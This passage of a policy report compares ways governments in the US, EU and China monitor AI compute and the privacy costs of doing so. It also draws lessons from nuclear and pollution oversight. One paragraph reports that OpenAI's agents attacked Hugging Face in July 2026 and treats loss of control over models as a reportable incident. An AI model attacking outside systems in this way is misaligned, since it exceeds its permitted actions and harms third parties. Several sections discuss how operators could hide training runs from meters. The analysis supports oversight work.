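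In *Patel*, the Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle dismantling. It refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. After the incidents of 2026, AI developers would find it harder to argue that their business is not inherently risky in this way. They could still point out that the United States has no comprehensive federal scheme for AI, since the Court treated such schemes as a mark of a closely regulated business.

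### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants year-round since the late 1970s, usually two to a site. Plant owners must provide an office and give inspectors the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The plants also offer a working precedent for a real-time feed from a private site to a regulator. Each has a data link to the Commission's operations centre, which the owner must activate within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency.

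The number of AI sites would be manageable. The United States has just over 50 nuclear plant sites, and Epoch AI's tracker listed 86 AI data centres worldwide. Finding enough people who understand the work would probably be harder than paying them.

Banks are a closer comparison, because bank examiners deal with records and software. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. These examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, but they can still miss trouble. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on one trading portfolio in 2012, when the agency had around 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio's figures out of routine reports and had not told the agency how fast the portfolio was growing.

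The government can inspect nuclear reactors and national banks because they need a licence or charter to operate, and inspection is a condition of both. Congress could similarly require a licence to train AI models above a compute threshold or to operate very large clusters. In the statute, Congress would have to explain why surprise visits are necessary, perhaps because a company can alter logs or copy weights within minutes, and list which records and rooms inspectors may see and at what times.

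Such a licence would not remove the rights of a cloud company's customers. Officials could read the provider's meters and usage logs, but would probably still need a warrant for a customer's training data. They could see much more at a developer that trains its own models in its own data centre, although they would probably need a warrant for its users' conversations too.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters is the proposal closest to bank supervision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company. A court applying *Burger* would want a definition, because owners have to know whether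 the inspections apply to them.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 cloud proposal

The United States came close to a reporting system for compute in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose the location and total computing power of very large clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that these companies report every quarter and include runs planned for the next six months. That advance notice would have made up for much of the delay in quarterly reporting.

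The order also covered compute providers with foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email and IP addresses. The third-party doctrine leaves records like these open to the government. But providers would also have had to determine whether a model was potentially dangerous, and the proposed rule left the method to the Secretary of Commerce.

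The cloud proposal also excluded American customers, which was a larger gap. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record and check domestic customers too if those customers used as much compute as frontier training requires. Otherwise, a foreign developer could also avoid the checks by renting through an American front company.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before either proposal became a final rule. Since then, no general federal rule has required companies that train frontier models in the United States to report the compute they use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement instead and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Under this arrangement, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer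 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Federal monitoring has shifted to compute abroad, through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient of some chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must list in its licence application any remote users from China and seven other places. A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

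Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s and says the list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore applies long before a customer has enough compute for a frontier training run.

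The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre must get authorisation if it starts serving a restricted customer with chips it already has. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to supply this information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

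WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres already providing significant compute to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients there are exempt if their suppliers send the Commerce Department monthly reports on the products.

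Under these rules, officials receive licence applications and monthly lists of hardware, and can demand records when they investigate, but they have no live view of a data centre. Suppliers and data centre operators do the daily monitoring, and the penalties give them good reason to do it. According to Mondaq (2026), the civil penalty for an export violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison.

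The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals. Congress never passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether the department can impose every part of the rule without it. The department also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the earlier advice may well challenge that claim in court.

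### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has broader powers over developers than the US federal government. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can require a company to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

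The Act also contains one deadline that could matter during training. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. A run on 100,000 H100s crosses that threshold after about three days, so even a company that waited until then would have to report by day 17, well before the run reached 10^26 FLOP. With 760,000 chips, the notice could arrive well after the run had passed 10^26. A company that follows the rule properly should report earlier, because it would have planned the run before reserving that many chips.

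These are powers to ask questions and receive notices. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not station officials at companies or give the Commission a continuous feed of compute data. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could use this to resist questions about a model it uses only internally, and the courts have not yet decided how far the exemption extends.

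### State laws and their deadlines

U.S. states have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

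New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) notes that Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

Short reporting deadlines help officials respond only if the company notices the incident and the law's definition covers it. Under California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The attack had begun at least ten days before OpenAI came forward.

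California may soon go much further. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would put every major AI company under continuous oversight by independent evaluators and let the state order a model shut down in an emergency. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan.

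The proposed cap would need more intrusive monitoring than a training threshold. The state would have to know which jobs were AI research and whether an AI system or a person was directing them. Only the company has that information, so the state would have to rely on the company's own labels or let evaluators check a sample of jobs. Checking jobs would again raise the legal questions about access to content.

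### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed nearly every form of access. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Saxena reports that it would require developers to publish information about their largest models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The original version would also have overridden some state laws. Trahan has since reworked the bill, so far without Obernolte's agreement. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

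Other bills would have the government examine models before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model and to information about its training. The agency would have 30 days for its examination, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk notes that the company could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but the safeguard would work only if the agency had enough staff to finish on time.

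Senator Adam Schiff announced another bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would require approval before an advanced model is released. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas.

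The SAFE AI Act takes up that idea most directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

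Not every AI company is opposed. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That is close to the access nuclear inspectors already have. Companies can agree to this without a new law, but they can also withdraw their agreement, so a statute would still matter.

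The table shows what each measure would give the authorities as of 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule on remote access | In force | Regular reports; company records on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | Access on request; notices and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reports only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mainly reports |
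| California governor's plan | Recommendations | Continuous, through independent evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | Reports and outside audits |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced | Access before release |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Review before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Continuous, through government evaluators |

The two proposals for continuous access rely on people inside the company. A resident evaluator could watch a live dashboard of compute use, but a bill would have to explicitly allow this and specify what the evaluator may send to the government.

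Passing any of these bills will be difficult even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, so a veto is a real possibility. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is up to 31 and 11 more than the Democrats will have.

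### National-security powers

Democratic governments also have powers that courts check less closely. In 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June. It did both without a new statute. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control law from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority, but those cases are harder to win. The exemption would also make it harder to challenge the remote-access rule.

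Intelligence law gives the government more access to the data itself. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer and billing records from communications companies without a judge's approval, and can usually forbid the company to mention it. In 2024 Congress expanded the group of businesses that must help with foreign-intelligence surveillance to include those with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which describes many data centres. A secret court approves the general procedures for this surveillance but does not review each foreign target.

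Britain has gone further on encryption than Lu thinks the United States lawfully could. Its Investigatory Powers Act lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. The law forbids companies to disclose such orders, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are or whether any concern AI.

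## What does China's government already see, and can it trust the data?

China's government can watch much of the country's AI computing capacity on a live display. No US agency is known to have anything similar. But officials built the system to share out spare capacity, and the part of the country's capacity they can't see is growing. China's binding AI rules mostly start to apply when a company offers a service to the public, so officials know less about what companies train and use internally. Many of the figures also come from the operators. China's pollution data have had the same problem for much longer, and economists have measured how wrong some of those data were.

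### The platform at Pengcheng Laboratory

Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, runs a test platform for a national computing network. The government wants the network to let customers in one region use spare computers in another. Most customers are in the east, where new data centres are expensive, while western provinces have plenty of land and energy but less demand. The East Data, West Computing programme has therefore steered construction towards eight hub regions.

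Wang and Wu (2026) described the platform in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The platform displays real-time data from the ten main clusters in the hubs and from some sites elsewhere. In June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72 per cent of national AI computing capacity. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second, almost exactly the rated speed of an H100 in the 16-bit number format that China uses for these figures, so the platform covered the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

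The platform's stated purpose is to allocate computing capacity. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that schedulers must know where computers are and how busy they are before assigning them work. Remote surgery, for example, needs an immediate response, while a training run can wait for a cheap slot far away. No public account shows officials using the platform to check whether a company is obeying AI rules.

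Officials can see far more capacity than they can direct. At the end of 2025, the national trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. To stop a job anywhere else, officials would have to order the operator to stop it.

The Pengcheng figures come from the National Data Administration, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is building its own system. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reported that ten provincial regions had joined by August 2025 and that all 31 should join by 2028. A plan for the system's regional nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, includes some supervision but doesn't mention checking AI training. Each registered computing resource gets a unique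 identifier, and local communications regulators collect real-time business information from suppliers, trading platforms and applications.

A related action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, covers "public" computing resources, which apparently means capacity that outside customers can use. If so, the plan could exclude a developer's private cluster, which is also absent from cloud companies' billing records.

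### How much computing the platform misses

The 72 per cent figure is already out of date because it uses the national total for the end of March 2026, which CGTN (2026) put at 1.88 million PFLOPS. By the end of July, the total had reached 2.45 million PFLOPS, according to Xinhua (高 and 向, 2026).

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI computing capacity | 1.88 million PFLOPS | 2.45 million PFLOPS |
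| Connected to the platform | 1.37 million | 1.45 million |
| Share connected | About 72% | About 59% |
| Not connected | 0.51 million | 1 million |
| Time for the unconnected part to do 10^26 FLOP | Just under 6 days | About 3 days |

In four months China added 570,000 PFLOPS of capacity, while the platform gained only 80,000. The industry ministry nevertheless announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). Unless the ministry's own system had far better coverage than the platform, it must have meant something looser than a live connection to every site.

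The times in the last row assume that the unconnected chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed and work as one machine. Nobody could pool them all like this, because they are probably of several makes and spread over many sites. But a tenth of July's unconnected capacity, gathered in one place, would complete a secret training run in about a month.

The unconnected chips are not all in remote places. The eight hubs and three newer development zones hold more than 85 per cent of national capacity. Even if every connected machine were in these areas, over a quarter of the national total would still be inside them but off the platform. Some of that capacity may be too new to have been connected.

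Official totals also differ. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count for the end of June, equal to 2.185 million PFLOPS. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2.4 million PFLOPS for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The two bodies may be counting different things. Computing capacity equal to the difference, 215,000 PFLOPS, could perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

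Epoch AI's work on smuggling provides a rough outside check on the official data. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents was about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million through 2025. The official figure for the end of that year was 1.59 million PFLOPS, which is reasonably close given how wide Epoch AI's range was.

The United States publishes no single national figure for compute because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it differently, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. Comparisons between countries also need to use the same number format. China's 1,882 exaflops (1.88 million PFLOPS) would be 120 to 230 exaflops under the more demanding standard used to rank supercomputers.

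### What one city collects

Local platforms can hold much more detail than the national display. An interface document from Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, lists the data that computing centres are to send to the municipal platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025):

- every AI chip, with its make, model, rated speed and server;
- every corporate customer, with its name, official registration number and industry;
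- how much capacity each customer used that day, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips;
- 24 hourly readings a day for each customer, showing how busy its processors, memory, storage and network were;
- each contract, with its price, dates and intended use.

An official with a spreadsheet could use these readings to spot a possible large training run. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 PFLOPS of capacity and its readings stay high day and night. The steady load would suggest training. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the customer would use about 1.7×10^23 FLOP a day and pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the 58th day, so the official would have almost two months to ask about it.

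The form for contracts is less helpful because its 13 codes for intended use, such as transport, medicine, finance and agriculture, include none for training a model. The computing centres also write the reports themselves. They encrypt and sign each one, which makes it hard to alter on the way to the platform, but a centre can still send a false report.

Even if a centre reports its overall "usage rate" honestly, the figure can mislead, because the document defines it as the share of the centre's capacity that customers have leased. If customers lease half the chips and leave them idle, the usage rate is still 50 per cent. The hourly readings would show that the chips were idle, but a ministry that received only the usage rate would not know.

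To turn such platforms into a compliance check, the government would have to fill several gaps.

| A compliance check needs | What the platforms have now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A rule to apply | Goals for sharing capacity | A training threshold or licence |
| Wide coverage | About 59% of national capacity | Many new or private clusters; chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Totals for each customer | Daily figures in Xiamen | Matching across cities and providers |
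| The type of job | Industry codes and load readings | Whether the job is training, and of which model |
| Accurate data | Signed self-reports | Comparison with power meters and surprise inspections |
| A way to stop a job | Scheduling control over a small share | An agency with that duty and a deadline |

The government owns the main electricity companies, so it could check data centres' reports against power readings, using ordinary technology and without asking the centres for anything. If a site reported 5,000 busy H100s and 5,000 idle ones, its power use should be well below the 14 megawatts that 10,000 busy chips would draw.

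### Rules for services offered to the public

China has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has instead issued rules for one technology after another. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* sets them out. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot meets them in roughly this order:

1. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register it before launch and, where the rules require, complete a security assessment.
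2. The company verifies the real identity of its users.
3. It labels AI-generated content twice, with a notice that people can see and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must look for the hidden marker.
4. It handles complaints and corrects unlawful output.

A 2024 technical standard gives an idea of what the security assessment involves. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with political content. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. The assessment deals mostly with what the model says and much less with dangerous abilities such as hacking.

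Registration of generative AI services is now routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new services in 2025, which brought the total to 748. By the end of February 2026 the total had reached 796, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Local offices had separately registered 481 applications built on models already on the list. A live product must display its model's name and its registration number, so anyone can spot a service without a number.

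Registration happens before launch and can prevent it, but the company may change the model later. Real names and hidden markers help officials trace misuse afterward, but they also affect users' privacy. The company itself screens requests as they arrive, as companies do in the United States.

In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide enforcement campaign. Its targets included services that had skipped registration, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels, and false or harmful AI-generated content. In June the CAC opened a platform for the public to report violations. The campaign suggests that the rules alone had not been enough. Campaigns can also make compliance uneven if companies take more care during a campaign than after it.

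### Research that stays inside the company

The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude research and development that the public cannot use. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months before having to register it under those rules. China oversees deployment and speech much more closely than training and internal use.

Newer rules on ethics reviews partly fill this gap. Since March 2026, most AI activities have needed approval from an ethics committee. Outside experts may also have to review some high-risk work, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. These reviews can bring a project to someone's attention before launch. But the organisation's own committee does most of them, and they don't provide a live record of the project's computing.

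China may adopt a broader AI law. The National People's Congress, its legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. In July 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up the law, and the standards authority approved work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A draft by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. The draft has no legal force, but such a licensing requirement could give the computing platforms a rule to enforce.

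### The power to demand data

Chinese law gives officials several ways to obtain data. Under the 2023 rules, a provider must cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. The Data Security Law requires organisations to hand over data that the police or state security agencies need to investigate crimes or protect national security. The National Intelligence Law adds a general duty to assist intelligence work.

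The National Data Administration (国家数据局) also surveys many companies about their data resources every year. The survey, set out in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), covers their total computing capacity, the share of their servers built for AI and the number of large models they have. The Statistics Law requires them to answer truthfully, completely and on time.

The survey is far too slow for real-time monitoring. Companies have until 28 February to report on the previous year, so officials could learn of a cluster that opened in January up to 14 months later. The survey also covers capacity but not how much computation each training run used. Officials check the answers partly by comparing them with the previous year's and querying large changes. A company that left out the same fifth of its chips every year would pass that check.

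The penalties are light too. According to 国家统计局's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), the law allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to answer or giving false data, and up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. The maximum is about $75,000, or the price of two or three H100s.

Officials are also legally required to keep survey data that could identify a company confidential, and they may use the data only for statistics. A regulator that fined a company because of its survey return would be breaking the law. This protection gives companies a reason to answer honestly. But the survey's rules also provide for sharing results with other bodies, including the police ministry, so a cautious manager might wonder how well the law would protect the company.

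The strict approval procedures for police and intelligence requests are mostly internal to the state. A company can sue a government agency in China, but the courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to block a demand that the leadership cares about. The National Data Administration could therefore probably get detailed records from nearly any company if the leadership wanted it to, though it is harder to know whether those records would be accurate.

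### What pollution meters show

Chinese cities once reported their own air quality, and officials wanted as many "blue sky days" as possible, meaning days when a pollution index stayed below a set level. In 2014 Ghanem and Zhang found signs of manipulation in the number of days that fell just inside the limit. Between 2013 and 2015 the central government built about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities, according to a 2026 slide presentation on *Strategic Capture Of Monitors Evidence from Pollution Control in China*. The new stations reported in real time, which gave local officials less opportunity to edit the numbers.

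Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automated monitoring to measure how inaccurate the old reports had been. Cities automated on different days. The air should not suddenly get dirtier on the day someone switches on a new meter, so a jump in the reported figures that day probably comes from the reporting. Across 654 before-and-after comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

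If the automated readings were right, a city that used to report 100 units of pollution actually had about 135, so the old figures left out roughly a quarter of it. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. After automation, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had misled the public as well as the ministry.

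Automatic meters can still give false readings. In 2016 officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of monitoring equipment with cotton gauze, and courts later jailed several of them. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, in Shanxi province, of interfering with six monitoring stations about a hundred times. The slides on the capture of monitors describe how collusive ties form after a reform and lead, through procurement, to under-reporting. Changing who operates the meters may therefore not solve the problem, because the people being monitored can try to influence the new operators too.

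Meters on the polluter's own premises are a closer parallel to AI monitoring. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, studied devices that automatically measure the gases in power-plant chimneys. After stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect in July 2014, the concentrations that plants reported fell by about 14 per cent on average. The researchers compared these reports with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide near the plants. The two matched less well in the regions with the toughest limits, where plants reported large cuts that did not appear in the satellite data.

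This mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a satellite measures the air over a wide area, which may contain gas from other factories. But the mismatch appeared where plants had the most to gain from a false reading, so inspectors would know where to look first.

American polluters also respond to how they are monitored. Many US air monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap was larger when a city risked breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that some local governments helped to time the reductions.

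The 35 per cent and 1.6 per cent figures measure different things, so they can't show how much more honest one country is than the other. The Chinese figure measures how far reports changed when automation replaced local reporting. The American monitors may have been accurate on the days they ran, but those days were not typical.

Companies in democracies have also falsified readings. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. University researchers in the United States found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and American regulators made the company's admission public in 2015. The cheating had gone on for years by then, but the researchers had been free to test the cars and publish their results.

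### What carries over to AI

Live data are not necessarily accurate. The Pengcheng display may refresh every few seconds, but a computing centre can still send it false numbers. Greenstone and colleagues found that data improved greatly when automation made it harder for local officials to alter them. A similar change for computing would send readings directly from sealed power meters and network counters to a central agency, so that neither the operator nor the city could edit them.

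The number of sites would be manageable, since there are 1,129 computing facilities, fewer than the 1,500 air stations. But unlike an air station, which can stand in a park or on a public roof, a computing meter has to be inside the operator's building or on the cable that supplies it. Such a meter would resemble those in power-plant chimneys, and inspectors would have to guard against the same kind of tampering.

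Independently checking a data centre's compute reports would be harder than checking a power plant's emissions reports, because satellites can measure sulphur dioxide near the plant but cannot count FLOP. Inspectors would need electricity records and chip inventories to tell whether the data centre's reports were plausible.

Zou's result applies most directly to scheduled inspections. A developer can't hide a month-long training run between readings if the meter runs all the time. But the developer could move the work to a site without a meter, and about 41 per cent of China's capacity was not on the platform in July.

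The error may also be in the opposite direction. Polluters wanted to report low numbers, but Chinese computing centres now have reasons to report high ones, because large capacity and busy machines help to justify public investment. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were idle. Xinhua reported that the industry ministry put overall utilisation at 71.4 per cent in mid-2026. Both figures could be right, because they are more than a year apart and cover different facilities. The ministry may also count leased machines as used, as Xiamen does.

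If China introduced a limit on training, a centre that had exaggerated its use to win investment would have an incentive to understate it, and might hide a customer's largest job. Officials couldn't correct the figures by adjusting them by a fixed percentage, because the errors would change with the rules.

Operators with smuggled chips have a further reason to misreport, because American investigators want to find those chips. An operator might leave them off an official inventory, or give a false model number, in case the list leaked. This motive is only a guess, but such misreporting could affect a lot of capacity.

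### Local officials and favoured firms

The central government sets most AI policy, but local offices handle much of the daily work. They accept registrations, run platforms like Xiamen's and deal with companies' managers. Their interests may differ from those of the ministries in Beijing, because a local leader's career can depend on the growth, investment and prestige that a successful AI developer provides.

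If such a company wanted to exceed a national limit on training, city officials could warn it before an inspection, accept an implausible explanation or delay a report until the training was finished. The ministry would then not know about the violation, even though it had all the legal powers it needed. Pollution control provides good evidence that local officials sometimes undermine central monitoring, since officials in Xi'an were among those who tampered with the monitors. For AI, this is still a prediction based on similar incentives. Anhui province, for example, has strongly backed the speech-technology company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its growth strategy around data centres, but neither fact shows that officials have hidden a violation.

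Favoured firms can also put pressure on national regulators. An agency that can't defy senior politicians may leave a national champion alone, particularly if the government thinks it is in a technological race. China created a separate electricity regulator in the early 2000s, but the planning agency kept important powers, such as setting prices. The government abolished the regulator as a separate body in 2013.

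However, central control can be very effective once the leadership decides to use it. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Few companies had better connections, so the decision shows that these may not help a firm much when the leadership turns against it. It also suggests that strict enforcement depends on the leadership's priorities at the time.

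Beijing has bypassed local officials before. From 2016 it sent central inspection teams to the provinces to investigate pollution, and it took over running the national air-monitoring stations from local governments. It could do the same for computing by giving a central agency its own meters and inspectors. That would reduce local interference, but it would not help if the central government wanted to protect a developer.

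### The example of nuclear power

China's civil nuclear industry is the best evidence that regulation can work without political independence. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry and answers to the same leadership as the state companies it regulates, but it has technical staff, licenses each reactor and keeps inspectors at the plants. China has about 60 reactors in operation and has reported no accident at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale.

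Outside experts contribute too. The International Atomic Energy Agency has reviewed China's safety regulation at the government's invitation and also inspects some civil facilities to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. China chooses which facilities are eligible for those inspections. (Whether it would accept similar checks on AI is a question about treaties.)

Several conditions make nuclear safety easier to enforce. A handful of state-owned groups run the plants, and nobody can hide a power reactor in an ordinary warehouse. Operators have nothing to gain from an accident, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal from a secret training run. Nuclear regulators and companies mostly want the same outcome, so companies have less to lose by reporting honestly.

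Even this success depends partly on information from outside. In June 2021 CNN reported that the French company Framatome, a partner in the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong, had warned the US government of a possible radiological threat there. Two days later the Chinese regulator said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings and that the plant was operating within its safety limits. The operator shut the reactor for repairs at the end of July. The regulator may have handled the fault properly, but the public learned of it through CNN's report of Framatome's warning.

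A similar system of resident inspectors would be practical for the largest AI sites. Global Times reports that China had 42 large AI computing clusters at the end of 2025, fewer than it has reactors. Inspectors there could check the chips in the racks against the inventory, and the power readings against the reported load. They would need to report to a central agency and change posts often enough to avoid becoming too close to the companies they inspect.

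## What does monitoring cost in privacy, and what limits its misuse?

How much AI monitoring intrudes on privacy depends mainly on which data the government collects. Officials learn almost nothing about the people who use a data centre by counting its chips, but a log of chatbot conversations may contain users' illnesses, debts and political views. The table sorts the data into five levels, from least to most intrusive.

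| Data | What it reveals about users | What it reveals about trade secrets | Rules it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power figures | Almost nothing | The size of a site and how busy it is | Registration of large sites; caps on capacity |
| Chip-hours with customer identity | Which companies and people rent compute, and how much | When a developer starts a big job, and its scale | Compute thresholds; bans on serving certain customers |
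| Detailed machine measurements | When people use a service; possibly what they discuss, if the readings are very fine | The type of job and the rough size of the model | Limits that apply to training but not to other work |
| Committed records of each job | Nothing from the hashes alone; a great deal if someone opens the records | The number and timing of jobs; the model and settings in opened records | Lists of approved models; bans on undeclared training |
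| Prompts, training data and weights | Private conversations and personal files | Nearly everything of value that a developer owns | Bans on particular uses; rules on training data |

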